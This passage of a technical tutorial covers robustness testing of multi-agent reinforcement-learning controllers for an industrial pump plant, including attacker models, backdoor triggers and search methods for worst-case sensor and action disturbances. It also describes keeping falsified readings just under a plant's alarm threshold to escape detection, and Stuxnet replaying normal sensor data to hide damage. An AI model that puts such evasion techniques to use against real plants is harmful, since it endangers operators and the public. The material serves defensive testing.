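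It is easy to underestimate how many agents a fault will affect. Li and colleagues tested observation errors of ε = 0.1 on all agents and ε = 0.2 on a single agent, and found that robustness to one kind of disturbance doesn't guarantee robustness to another. A plant's list of faults therefore needs to include both smaller errors that affect every agent and larger errors that affect only one. To find faults that could affect several agents at once, the engineer can look for shared causes, such as a common power supply or network switch. Calibration can also be a shared cause. If a technician calibrates ten gauges against the same faulty reference, all ten will be wrong in the same direction at once.

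Duration includes how often the error may change. Gu and colleagues' disturbances can act at every step, once per run or at other intervals, and this timing strongly affects how much of the error a policy can filter out. If a gauge has independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 bar, averaging 100 readings reduces that to 0.005 bar, so a policy with memory can filter out most of the error. Averaging does not reduce a constant offset of 0.05 bar.

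If every budget is very large, no useful controller can meet them. Schott and colleagues warn that a policy trained to do equally well under extremely broad disturbances eventually gives every action the same probability. For example, if a 0 to 10 bar gauge could be wrong by 10 bar, its reading would contain no information, and the controller would do best to ignore it.

### What ε = 0.1 means in bar

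Research papers usually give ε without a unit, because engineers rescale sensor readings before feeding them to a neural network. To convert ε back, multiply it by the instrument's span and divide by the width of the scaled range:

$$\text{error} = \varepsilon \times \frac{\text{span of the instrument}}{\text{width of the scaled range}}$$

For a pressure transmitter that measures 0 to 10 bar, with readings scaled to 0 to 1, the research perturbation budget of ε = 0.1 equals 0.1 × 10 / 1 = 1 bar. If the transmitter is accurate to 0.1% of span, its normal error is at most 0.01 bar, so the budget is 100 times the maximum normal error. If the readings are scaled to −1 to 1 instead, the same ε equals 0.1 × 10 / 2 = 0.5 bar.

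Another common way to normalize readings is to subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation. The error is then ε times the standard deviation, regardless of the instrument's span. For a pressure that normally has a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, ε = 0.1 means an error of 0.02 bar.

| Scaling of the 0–10 bar transmitter | ε = 0.1 means | Compared with an accuracy of 0.01 bar |
|---|---|---|
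| 0 to 1 | 1 bar | 100 times |
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 bar | 50 times |
| Standardized, standard deviation 0.2 bar | 0.02 bar | 2 times |

The same ε can describe anything from a slightly worn gauge to a badly broken one. A team that fails at 1 bar may still cope with ordinary instrument error, and passing at 0.02 bar does not show that a team can handle a broken gauge. If a gauge reads zero when the true pressure is 4 bar, the error is 4 bar, or ε = 0.4 on the 0 to 1 scale, which exceeds even the 0.2 that Li and colleagues allow for a single agent. Temperature and age can also push real errors beyond the data-sheet accuracy.

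A single ε for all sensors is also a problem because their ranges differ. With 0 to 1 scaling, ε = 0.1 means an error of 1 bar on this transmitter but 20°C on a thermometer that measures 0 to 200°C. It is better to choose a physical error for each instrument and then convert it to ε.

For actions, ε may measure how often a disturbance occurs rather than its size. Li and colleagues write a disturbed policy as $\varepsilon\hat{\pi} + (1-\varepsilon)\pi$, where $\pi$ is the normal policy and $\hat{\pi}$ the disturbed one. If both are probabilities over actions, ε = 0.1 means that the disturbed policy chooses the action at about one step in ten. A valve that should stay 40% open could then open fully for that step. If the formula instead averages two valve commands, 40% and 100%, the valve opens to 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46%. Anyone applying such a result to a plant needs to check whether the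 software switches between policies or averages their commands.

### What an attacker can reach and know

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a widely used classification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong outputs, or extract private information. The capabilities include control over training data, the model, the inputs it receives in use, and source code. Some attackers can only send the model inputs and observe its outputs.

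NIST uses *poisoning* to mean corrupting the training data or the model. In a backdoor attack, which is one form of poisoning, the attacker also controls inputs to the deployed model and can add a trigger pattern to them. A pump controller with a backdoor might behave normally until two readings reach a particular combination. An ordinary performance test would probably never include that combination, so the list should also cover who can change the training data and code.

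NIST leaves accidental failures out of its classification. An engineer who copied it would have a list with no drifting gauges or sticking valves, which is one reason to start from the places in the plant where things go wrong. For deliberate disturbances, however, its three levels of knowledge are useful:

- A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, including the network's weights and its training data.
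- A *gray-box* attacker knows part of it, such as the network's architecture but not its weights.
- A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system but may be able to query it and see its outputs.

Andam and colleagues go further and consider an attacker who can read and slightly change the agents' observations but can't see their actions or query their policies, and another who can add errors without reading anything. They argue that an attack is more plausible the less it requires, which they write as plausibility ≈ 1 / assumption strength, and they note that stealing the weights would already be a successful attack. The relation is an intuition, not a measured frequency, but it seems reasonable.

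Keeping the weights secret may not protect the team, though. The attacker who could only read and change observations did significant damage in the simulated tasks after collecting as few as 1,000 samples. If each sample is one time step and the pumps' controllers act once a second, that is about 17 minutes of recording.

All of these scenarios assume that the attacker is already inside the system and can change observations, as Andam and colleagues acknowledge. Gaining that access may be the hardest part of attacking a plant. Access and knowledge don't always go together. A supplier's former employee might have a copy of the networks but no way to reach the gauges, and someone who can tamper with one gauge might know nothing about the networks.

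According to NIST, researchers study white-box attacks, despite their strong assumptions, mainly to test a system against the worst case. If a team of agents withstands every disturbance within a budget, it also withstands those from less informed attackers with the same budget. In practice, engineers have to rely on search algorithms that may miss the worst disturbance, so passing the test doesn't prove that the team withstands them all. Failing it shows that a harmful disturbance exists, but not that anyone is likely to produce it.

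### Is the threat realistic?

A sceptical plant engineer could object that an intruder who can falsify sensor data doesn't need a learned controller to do harm. An ordinary PID loop will raise the pressure if the intruder makes the sensor report 2 bar when the pressure is 4 bar. An intruder who can command the valve directly doesn't need to falsify the reading.

Official accounts of real intrusions largely support this objection. In December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by operating circuit breakers remotely, according to an alert from the US Department of Homeland Security. In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a Norwegian dam and released water for about four hours, and Norway's security police later blamed pro-Russian hackers. In both cases the intruders misused ordinary control functions without needing to know how a controller computes its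 actions. For a team of learned controllers, the closest equivalent is an intruder who takes over one agent's valve or pump, so that attack belongs on the list.

Some attackers have shown much deeper knowledge. US prosecutors allege that in 2017 intruders installed malware in a refinery's safety instrumented system, triggering two emergency shutdowns. They must have studied that equipment closely, and such a group might well be able to obtain a copy of a neural network. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, hid the damage by replaying recordings of normal sensor readings during its attack, according to the security consultant Ralph Langner. None of these intruders tuned small sensor errors to mislead a learned policy, so preparing for white-box attacks of that kind is a precaution rather than a response to known incidents.

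One reply to the objection is that small changes may pass plausibility checks. Suppose a second gauge measures the same pressure, and an alarm sounds when the two differ by more than 0.3 bar. A reading falsified by 0.2 bar would not set off the alarm. A PID loop that follows the false reading would typically settle about 0.2 bar from its target, which is a modest and predictable error. With a team of neural networks, the effect is not guaranteed to be modest or predictable, because a small change in one reading might switch an agent to a very different action and the others would then react to it. If that happens, an intruder could cause serious harm without setting off the alarm. This also suggests setting the budget just below the level at which the plant's own checks would react. Here that level is 0.3 bar, or ε = 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale, less than a third of the usual 0.1. If an intruder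 could falsify both gauges, this check would no longer limit the error.

Natural faults and attacks can look alike. In 2000, a former contractor repeatedly interfered with sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Australia, and staff at first looked for technical faults. In 2011, an early report attributed a broken water pump in Illinois to a foreign intruder, but the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI found no evidence of an intrusion. A controller that receives a reading 0.2 bar too high will respond the same way whether the cause is an attacker or a loose connection.

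Random faults are more likely to produce the worst case for some disturbances than for others. Suppose each of the two pumps has a gauge that reads 0.2 bar too high or too low, and the errors can change every second for ten seconds. There are 2²⁰ possible patterns, so random errors would match the worst one about once in a million tries. If each gauge's error is constant instead, there are only four patterns, and chance would produce the worst one a quarter of the time. Testing against constant worst-case errors is therefore worthwhile even at a plant that expects no attackers, while rapidly changing, coordinated errors matter mainly if someone might cause them on purpose.

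### A first list for the two pumps

At a real plant, the figures would come from calibration records, maintenance history and alarm settings. With invented but plausible figures, the list might begin like this:

| Disturbance | Size | Agents affected | Duration | What its source knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge drift | Constant error of up to 0.05 bar | One | 8 hours | Nothing |
| Shared calibration error | Constant error of up to 0.05 bar, same direction | Both | Until the next calibration | Nothing |
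| Gauge failure | Reading drops to zero | One | 4 hours | Nothing |
| Pump stuck at its current speed | Ignores all commands | One | 4 hours | Nothing |
| Pump wear | 10% less capacity | Both | Permanent | Nothing |
| False readings below the alarm limit | Up to 0.2 bar, changing every second | Both | 10 minutes | Both networks' weights |
| Takeover of one controller | Any speed the motor allows | One | 10 minutes | Both networks' weights |

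The limits are set at ten minutes on the assumption that an operator would notice the problem and step in by then. If the plant runs unattended at night, the attacks could last for hours, and the list should include that longer duration.

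## How worst-case disturbances are found

The list for the two pumps gives the limits of each disturbance but not the most harmful disturbance within those limits. If both gauges can misread by up to 0.2 bar, and the errors can change every second for ten minutes, there are 1,200 separate errors to choose, far too many to find the worst combination by chance. Researchers therefore use search algorithms, which they run in a simulator against a trained team whose policies no longer change.

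### How small errors add up

A neural network repeatedly multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. In a simplified policy with 30 readings, suppose every weight is either 0.5 or −0.5 and every reading is wrong by 0.02. If each error has the same sign as its weight, the output changes by 30 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.3. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel, and the output typically changes by √30 × 0.5 × 0.02, about 0.055. Real networks aren't linear, but over a small range of inputs they often behave much like this simplified policy.

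A small error can also change an agent's action abruptly. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value might rate "hold" at −10.0 and "raise" at −10.1. An error that increases the estimate for "raise" by slightly more than 0.1 relative to "hold" makes the agent raise the speed when it should hold it.

Errors add up across a team in the same way. Suppose N agents should jointly supply a fixed total, each disturbance shifts one agent's output by 0.1, and the loss is the squared error of the total. If ten agents all shift in the same direction, the total is wrong by 1.0 and the loss is 1.0. If each shift is up or down at random, the loss is only 0.1 on average, because the products of different agents' errors are as often negative as positive and average out to zero. In general,

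$$L_{\text{worst}} = (0.1N)^2 = 0.01N^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{random}}] = 0.01N.$$

| Agents | Loss with all shifts in one direction | Average loss with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.0 |

The effect of a worst-case disturbance grows with the square of the number of agents, while the effect of random noise grows linearly, so tests with random noise are less informative about the worst case for larger teams.

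A larger team usually has to supply a larger total. If each agent supplies 10 units, shifts in the same direction make the total wrong by 1% whether there are ten agents or a hundred, while the typical error from independent random shifts falls from about 0.3% with ten agents to 0.1% with a hundred. Adding agents averages out independent noise but gives no protection against errors with a common direction, such as the shared calibration error on the list for the pumps. The example assumes that no supervisory loop measures and corrects the total flow. Such a loop would remove most of a constant error.

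In other tasks, agents fail because their information conflicts. Andam and colleagues give the example of a team in the computer game StarCraft whose members need to attack the same weakened enemy. Each agent reads the enemies' health, and changing those readings by a few hundredths may be enough to make two agents pick different targets. An error can also spread to agents whose own sensors work correctly. For example, if a false reading makes pump 1 speed up, the pressure really does rise, and pump 2's controller responds to it.

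### The search problem

With $\delta_{i,t}$ as the error in agent $i$'s observation at time $t$, the worst-case disturbance solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta_{i,t} \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ |\mathcal{M}_t| \le M.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the set of agents affected at time $t$, and $M$ is the largest number of agents that the budget allows to be affected at once. Agents outside the set receive correct observations. The policies are fixed, so the search can change only the errors.

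Zhou and Liu point out that finding the worst-case false observations is a problem of the same form as training a team. The false observations take the place of actions, and the reward is the negative of the team's reward. The problem is therefore another Dec-POMDP and just as hard to solve exactly. Practical methods only approximate the minimum of the team's reward, so the true worst case may be worse than any they find.

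### One gradient step on one agent

The simplest method that uses the network itself is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from research on image classifiers. It needs the agent's weights. The error it adds is

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{o_i} L(o_i, a_i)\big),$$

where $a_i$ is the action the agent would normally take and $L$ rises as that action becomes less likely. The gradient contains one number per reading, which gives the rate at which $L$ rises with that reading. For an agent with three readings, it might be (0.8, −0.3, 0.05). With ε = 0.1, the method then shifts the readings by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. The expected rise in $L$ is 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.05) = 0.115, the most that any error within the budget could achieve if the network were linear.

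Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the calculation in smaller steps and cuts any error that exceeds the budget back to the limit. It can find errors with larger effects when the gradient changes between steps, but it takes more computation.

In this form, both methods make an agent depart from its usual action without checking whether the team performs worse. If pump 1 slows slightly, pump 2 may compensate. An error that changed pump 1's speed by the same amount at a worse moment could do much more harm.

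### Adversaries that learn

One way to find disturbances that lower the team's reward is to train a second policy, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. It receives the correct observations and outputs false ones, and its reward is the negative of the team's reward. Unlike a single gradient step, it can learn to plan, for example by doing little harm now to steer the team into a worse state later. Zhou and Liu adapted ATLA, a single-agent method of this kind, to teams by training the adversaries with MAPPO.

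Worst-case disturbances are hard to find because there are so many possibilities. If an agent has 30 readings and the adversary can raise, lower or leave each one unchanged, there are about 200 trillion possible observations for that agent alone. An adversary trained to disturb one fixed set of agents also has to start training again when the set changes.

A two-step method simplifies the search by first choosing a harmful action and then looking for an observation that induces it. The agent with 30 readings may have only ten actions, so the first step has far fewer options to search. In PAAD, a method of this type, a learned "director" chooses the harmful joint action and an "actor" generates the observations. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lin and colleagues had already applied the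 same idea to a cooperative team in 2020. The second step fails if no observation within the budget makes the agent take the chosen action.

### A badly behaving teammate

In the last entry on the list for the pumps, someone takes over a whole controller, which false observations don't cover. Li and colleagues test this case by training one rogue agent to mislead its teammates through its own actions, without altering their sensors or networks. The rogue agent doesn't need access to its teammates' weights, but it trains in a simulator that provides the full state and a reward for harming the team.

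To influence its teammates, the rogue agent needs a measure of influence. Mutual information is an obvious candidate. It measures how much the rogue's action $a_r$ reduces the uncertainty about teammate $j$'s next action $a'_j$:

$$I = H(a'_j \mid s, \mathbf{a}_{-r}) - H(a'_j \mid s, a_r, \mathbf{a}_{-r})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\mathbf{a}_{-r}$ are the other agents' current actions. However, the rogue can raise $I$ without influencing the other agents. If pump 1 learned to speed up whenever pump 2 was about to, its actions would predict pump 2's well, but pump 2 would behave as before.

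The researchers therefore drop the second term, which rewards this kind of adaptation. They then replace what is left with a measure of how close each teammate's predicted action is to a harmful target. A network trained on past behaviour makes the predictions, and another reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which targets harm the team most. Both are needed only in training. The rogue's reward is

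$$r^{\text{AMI}} = r^{\text{rogue}} + \lambda \cdot \text{influence},$$

where AMI stands for adversarial minority influence and $\lambda$ sets how much the influence counts.

AMI did more harm than the compared methods in ten of twelve tasks. Six of the tasks were in StarCraft, and in the other six, agents controlled the joints of a simulated robot. The paper shows these results as curves without exact figures. In a battle of ten marines against eleven, the teammates split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, and they then fired at different targets instead of the same one. When the researchers put the dropped term back, AMI became weaker on one robot task than an older method with no influence measure.

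The experiments always made the first agent in the team the rogue, so they don't show which agent would be most dangerous if it went rogue. They suggest that a stuck pump is too mild a substitute for a hostile one, because holding pump 1 at a constant speed would not test whether a changing speed could mislead pump 2.

### Critical-agent testing

A *critical agent* is one whose action at a given moment has the greatest effect on the team's result. The critical agent can change from one step to the next. Zhou and Liu's method, RTCA, therefore selects which agents to disturb at every time step, chooses a harmful action for each, and then searches for observations that induce those actions.

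The selection requires an estimate of how good or bad any joint action would be for the team. QMIX has such an estimate, but it serves only in training and assumes that all agents will act well, so it may be wrong about the bad joint actions that matter here. Zhou and Liu train a new one with SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Its training target is

$$r + \gamma\, \tilde{Q}(s', \mathbf{a}'),$$

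where $\mathbf{a}'$ is the joint action that the team actually takes next. In the earlier Q-learning example, a reward of −2 and a best next value of −10 gave a target of −11. If the team's actual next action is worth only −15, the SARSA target is −2 + 0.9 × (−15) = −15.5. During this training, the agents sometimes act at random, so that the estimate also covers joint actions that a well-trained team would avoid.

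The search for the worst agents and actions uses *differential evolution*, an optimization method that improves a population of candidate solutions. Each candidate lists the $M$ agents to disturb and the action each of them should take. The algorithm starts with 400 random candidates and creates new ones from three existing candidates at a time:

$$D_{\text{new}} = D_1 + 0.5\,(D_2 - D_3)$$

With one agent to disturb, the three candidates might be (agent 3, action 2), (agent 7, action 4) and (agent 1, action 4). The new candidate then has agent number 3 + 0.5 × (7 − 1) = 6 and action number 2 + 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 2. The algorithm mixes it with an existing candidate and keeps the result if the SARSA estimate gives it a lower team value. The method needs no gradient, which is useful because agent numbers and discrete actions have none.

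Evolutionary search is unnecessary in a small team, because a computer could evaluate every combination of disturbed agents and actions. With eight agents and ten actions each, there are 80 combinations if one agent is disturbed and 2,800 if two are. The search becomes worthwhile in larger teams, since choosing five agents out of 30 and an action for each gives about 14 billion combinations.

The last step finds an observation that makes each selected agent take the harmful action $\hat{a}_i$ instead of its normal action $z_i$. It takes one gradient step to lower

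$$L(\tilde{o}_i) = -\log \pi_i(\hat{a}_i \mid \tilde{o}_i) + \log \pi_i(z_i \mid \tilde{o}_i)$$

and clips any reading that leaves its valid range. If the policy gives the harmful action a probability of 0.2 and the normal action 0.7, $L$ is 1.25. If the change in the observation moves these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, $L$ falls to −0.22. Any negative value means that the agent now prefers the harmful action to its usual one.

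The method needs the full state to compute the team estimate, and it needs the policies' weights to compute the gradient step. A tester who owns the controllers and the simulator has both. The 2023 version handles only discrete actions, such as lower, hold and raise, but in 2024 the same group extended it to continuous actions and tested it on simulated industrial tasks.

### The 2023 StarCraft results

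Zhou and Liu tested the method on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one soldier and the team must defeat the computer's army. The teams used QMIX or VDN, an older algorithm that simply adds the agents' values, and had trained for two million steps. The budget was ε = 0.1 for every reading, and each test ran for 32 episodes. On the map 3s5z, where the team has three soldiers of one type and five of another, the win rates were:

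| Disturbance | QMIX, one agent | QMIX, two agents | VDN, one agent | VDN, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 84% | 84% |
| Random noise | 94% | 94% | 74% | 87% |
| Gradient step (FGSM) | 65% | 13% | 42% | 3% |
| Learned adversary (ATLA) | 84% | 81% | 77% | 81% |
| Two-step (PAAD) | 65% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Critical-agent (RTCA) | 32% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

A tester who used only random noise would have concluded that the QMIX team was safe. Zhou and Liu even infer from the team's slightly higher win rate that some noise helps the agents. But with so few episodes, the difference between 90% and 94% is a single win, which could easily be chance. The gap between 65% and 32% is about ten wins, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

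The team's average reward fell by much less than its win rate. When the critical-agent method disturbed one agent, the QMIX team's reward fell only 16%, from 19.52 to 16.35, because the game also gives points for damaging enemies in a lost battle. A plant could have the same problem if its reward counted energy savings in a run that ended in an emergency shutdown.

The SARSA estimate mattered on this map. When the researchers replaced it with QMIX's own team value, the QMIX team still won 48% of its battles with one agent disturbed. An estimate trained on one team also worked fairly well against the other. The QMIX team won 48% of its battles when the attack used the VDN team's estimate, and the VDN team won 13% when it used the QMIX team's.

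Critical-agent testing didn't always lower the win rate the most. On the map 8m, which has eight identical marines, the QMIX team still won 84% of games when critical-agent testing affected one agent, compared with 77% under the two-step method. Zhou and Liu suggest that identical agents may be equally critical, so a random choice often works too. On 2s3z, the plain gradient method lowered the VDN team's win rate to 45%, compared with 52% under critical-agent testing. They attribute this to the team's weak performance, which made the value estimate less accurate. Each gap is only about two wins, so the methods were roughly equal in these cases.

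The comparison also somewhat favours the researchers' method. It chose which agents to disturb, whereas the researchers picked agents at random for the other methods. They also trained both learned adversaries to disturb the whole team, then let them disturb only one or two agents. A learned adversary trained to disturb only one agent might have done better than the ones in the table.

### Disturbing observations and actions together

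In a plant, a gauge can drift while a valve is sticking. The state-action joint attack in *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) searches for the worst combination of a false observation and a changed action. It first uses PGD to find a harmful error in the observations of some randomly selected agents. The agents choose actions based on these false observations, and a second PGD search then changes those actions before they take effect.

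Both searches use the critic from training. Because the critic can be wrong, the search doesn't rely on it alone. It maximizes

$$-0.01\,Q + 0.99\,\lVert a' - a^{(0)} \rVert_2,$$

where $a^{(0)}$ is the original joint action and $a'$ the disturbed one. The search therefore favours actions that the critic rates as bad and that also differ greatly from what the agents would normally do. It considers one time step at a time and can miss a disturbance that does little harm now but leads to a trap later.

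The researchers tested SAJA on simulated chases with three agents and one prey or six agents and two prey. The budget was 0.02 for observations and 0.05 for actions, and each result averages five runs of 500 episodes. The largest drop occurred in a team of three trained with FACMAC, a relative of MADDPG whose single critic combines the agents' values through a mixing network. With all three agents disturbed, the results were:

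| Disturbance | Average reward | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 194.66 | – |
| Random, actions only | 190.99 | 1.9% |
| Gradient search, observations only | 189.20 | 2.8% |
| Random, observations only | 180.58 | 7.2% |
| Gradient search, actions only | 179.34 | 7.9% |
| Random, both | 177.22 | 9.0% |
| SAJA, both | 175.38 | 9.9% |

Combining the two searches did more harm than either alone in 10 of the 12 settings with ordinary teams, although the effects were small. SAJA also lowered the rewards of several teams trained to withstand disturbances.

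In all 12 settings in the table, random errors in the observations did more harm than the gradient search over observations, although a good search should find errors at least as harmful as random ones. Guo and colleagues don't explain this result. The paper's measurements show that the gradient search changed the agents' actions less than random errors did, which may be part of the reason. SAJA's lead over random errors in both observations and actions is also small. The lead is 1.8 points, about the same as the uncertainty in an average over 2,500 episodes, because rewards varied by about 90 points between episodes. The 2.8% drop from the observation search therefore reflects the weakness of the search more than the robustness of the team, and a tester who ran only that search would have underestimated the danger.

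The researchers also varied how the budget was divided. An error of 0.03 in both observations and actions did about as much harm as an error of 0.08 in the actions alone. A team that passes separate tests for drifting gauges and sticking valves can still fail when both faults occur at once, even if each is smaller than in its own test.

### Searching without the weights

The gradient methods need the policies' weights, which a plant operator may not have if the supplier keeps them secret. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AdapAM, a method that uses imitations of the policies instead. The paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in 2026.

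The method first trains a proxy for each agent from records of observations and actions. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the proxy's actions from the real agent's, and the proxy improves until the two are difficult to tell apart. At each time step, a selection policy picks one agent and then an action that would harm the team. Choosing the agent first keeps the number of options manageable. A gradient search on the proxy then finds a small change to the observation that makes the proxy take that action. The method applies the same change to the real agent's observation, which works only if the proxy imitates the agent closely enough.

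The method is only loosely "black-box", because its selection policy uses the full state of the environment and the researchers assume that they can control the selected agent's actions during training. A simulator can meet both conditions, so the method is more useful for testing a supplier's controllers than for judging what an outside attacker could do.

Chen and colleagues tested AdapAM in eight simulated environments, four of them StarCraft maps. They compared it with random noise on every agent, among other methods, and also measured the largest change in any reading. With a disturbance at every time step, the QMIX teams won as follows:

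| Map | Undisturbed | AdapAM, one agent at a time | Random noise, all agents | Largest change (AdapAM / noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.14 / 0.35 |
| 8m | 100% | 0% | 6% | 0.12 / 0.33 |
| bane_vs_bane | 100% | 22% | 16% | 0.16 / 0.37 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 28% | 23% | 0.19 / 0.39 |

On the two largest maps, random noise applied to every agent did more harm than a carefully chosen error in one agent, because one agent in 27 has limited influence and the noise was about twice as large. The same factors explain why random noise was almost harmless in the 2023 tests, where it affected one or two agents by up to 0.1, but very harmful in these tests, where it affected the whole team by more than 0.3. A ranking of methods is therefore of little use unless they were all allowed to disturb the same number of agents by the same amount.

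The results on 8m are hard to compare for similar reasons. In 2023, a QMIX team still won 84% of its games there under critical-agent testing, while AdapAM reduced a QMIX team's win rate to zero. The two studies used different teams, error sizes and rules for choosing agents.

### Searching with observations alone

Andam and colleagues use methods that require even less information. They look for errors that make the agents' observations conflict, on the theory that agents cooperate badly when they no longer agree about their surroundings.

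Their **Align** method records the agents' observations for a while and trains a network to predict each agent's observation from the others':

$$f_\theta(o_{-i}) \approx o_i$$

The predictions are good when the observations agree. The method searches for errors within the budget that make the predictions as bad as possible, usually with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), though a single step worked nearly as well. Because the search uses only observations, it cannot check whether the errors harm the team.

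The **Hadamard** method doesn't read the observations at all. It takes the signs of its errors from a Hadamard matrix, a grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half the columns. For three robots with four readings each, the errors could be:

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1** | +ε | +ε | +ε | +ε |
| **Robot 2** | +ε | −ε | +ε | −ε |
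| **Robot 3** | +ε | +ε | −ε | −ε |

The Hadamard pattern is designed for tasks in which agents must agree about something they all observe. For agents that jointly supply a fixed total, errors with mixed signs would partly cancel out, and errors in the same direction would do more harm. No pattern is worst for every team, so a tester needs to know what the agents have to coordinate.

The researchers ran both methods on 22 tasks: ten in which agents gather food on a grid, six in a simulated warehouse and six in StarCraft. In the warehouse, four robots fetch requested shelves, and each robot sees only the squares around it. The Hadamard method did slightly more harm than Align when the robots could see only a 3 × 3 area, but Align became more useful as their view widened. In three of the StarCraft tasks, the Hadamard method did little or no better than random noise. The noise was a demanding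 baseline because the researchers tried several kinds, including one-sided errors and errors that persist over time, and reported the most harmful.

Align's prediction network can also help choose which agents to disturb. The researchers selected the agents whose observations the others predicted best and gave them Hadamard errors. Disturbing these agents instead of randomly selected ones lowered the return by a further 6 percentage points on average in the warehouses and 11.5 in the food-gathering tasks. With three of four robots disturbed at ε = 0.15 in one of the warehouses, the further drop was 19 points. At ε = 0.05 with two robots, the disturbance was slightly less harmful than with random selection.

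A disturbance may also delay a team without stopping it from finishing its task. In one cooperative food-gathering task, Align made episodes 11% longer at ε = 0.1 and 189% longer at ε = 0.25. Andam and colleagues argue that testers often overlook such delays, even though the delays use electricity and computing time. For example, a warehouse test that counted only completed orders would not detect a delay even if every order took almost three times as long.

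## Planning a robustness test and reading its results

Search methods can find harmful disturbances, but a tester still has to decide which ones to try, what to measure and how many runs to make. For the two pumps, the plan could consist of seven tests:

| Test | What changes | What to measure | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed baseline | Only the starting state and the demand | Average reward, share of runs that break a plant limit | The team coordinates badly even without a fault |
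| Random noise | Both gauges err at random | Drop from the baseline | The controllers overreact to ordinary noise |
| Worst case, one agent | A search chooses large errors for one gauge | Lowest reward found, and for which gauge | The team depends too heavily on one agent |
| Worst case, all agents | A search chooses smaller errors for both gauges | Lowest reward found | Small errors add up across the team |
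| Action faults | One pump sticks, responds late or misses commands | Time outside the flow limits | The other controller doesn't compensate |
| Changed plant | Both pumps lose up to 10% of their capacity | Lowest reward across the range | The policies fit the simulator too closely |
| Recovery | Runs start where disturbed runs ended, with the disturbance gone | Share of runs that return to normal, and how long they take | The team overshoots or never settles |

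The tester should set the pass marks before seeing any results. For example, the flow might have to stay within 5 m³/h of its target for at least 59 minutes of each hour. Every test except the recovery test should start from the same states as the baseline, so that easier or harder starts can't explain a difference in results.

The action faults in the table resemble those in *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. It covers inaccurate execution, delays and dropped commands, and runs every disturbance at three levels of severity. Its measure of degradation accounts for runs that change from success to failure and from failure to success. These changes partly cancel out in an overall success rate, which can make a team look much less sensitive to a disturbance than it is. If 90 of 100 runs succeed undisturbed and 85 succeed with a disturbance,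 the disturbance may have made five successful runs fail, or it may have made 15 successful runs fail and ten failed runs succeed.

The number of runs grows quickly. *LIBERO-MOR* has 40 tasks, 22 disturbances, three severity levels and five random seeds, for a total of 13,200 runs. For the pumps, testing seven disturbances at three levels with 300 runs each would require 6,300 runs. If each run simulates an hour of pump operation and the simulator works 100 times faster than real time, all the pump runs would take 63 hours on one computer.

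A further test could combine disturbances, as the SAJA experiments did. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, lets testers combine false observations, inaccurate actions and changes in gravity or friction, each with its own size and frequency. The piece to be played stays the same. A plant test should likewise keep its goal and scoring fixed while the conditions change, because otherwise a lower score might only reflect stricter scoring.

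### A study with 82,620 measurements

Li and colleagues, whose formulas separate robustness from resilience, carried out a similar plan on a very large scale. Their 18 tasks came from four environments:

| Environment | Tasks | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | Two hands push, stack, turn, throw or catch objects |
| Quadrotors | 6 | Small drones fly to their goals, some of them among obstacles |
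| Traffic | 3 | Traffic lights work together on a 5 × 5 grid, or cars follow each other in a line |
| Grid voltage | 3 | Teams of 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters keep the voltage within limits |

All four environments are simulators, although the paper calls them "real-world". The hands and drones follow the design of real robots, and the voltage tasks use public data. The "real-world" label fits the traffic tasks least well. The researchers left out the only one based on a real street network, in Monaco, because its agents differ in what they observe and do.

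They trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents with different roles. Starting from default settings, they changed one setting at a time, which gave 34 versions. They trained each version with five random seeds and measured it in 27 ways: once undisturbed, once under each of 13 disturbances, and once recovering from each. The total is

$$5 \times 27 \times 18 \times 34 = 82{,}620.$$

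Most of these "experiments" are therefore repeated measurements of the same teams. Dividing by 27 gives 3,060 trained teams, but the real number may be higher because the formula has no factor for the three algorithms. The work took about 230,000 hours on graphics cards, or 26 years on a single card.

Six of the disturbances affect observations through random noise, errors chosen to change the agent's action as much as possible at each step, or errors from a learned adversary. Each type is applied either to all agents or, with a larger budget, to one. Another six affect actions in the same pattern. The last one changes the environment, and for it the researchers drew 50 random combinations of conditions and reported the worst result.

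Two details make the scores harder to interpret. The main text gives a budget of 0.2 for disturbing a single agent's actions, but according to the appendix, the learned version replaces that agent's policy completely. The changes to the environment also change the scoring. In the voltage tasks, for example, solar output varies between 70% and 130% of normal, but the permitted voltage limits vary too, so a low score may partly reflect a stricter limit.

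### Passing one test does not replace another

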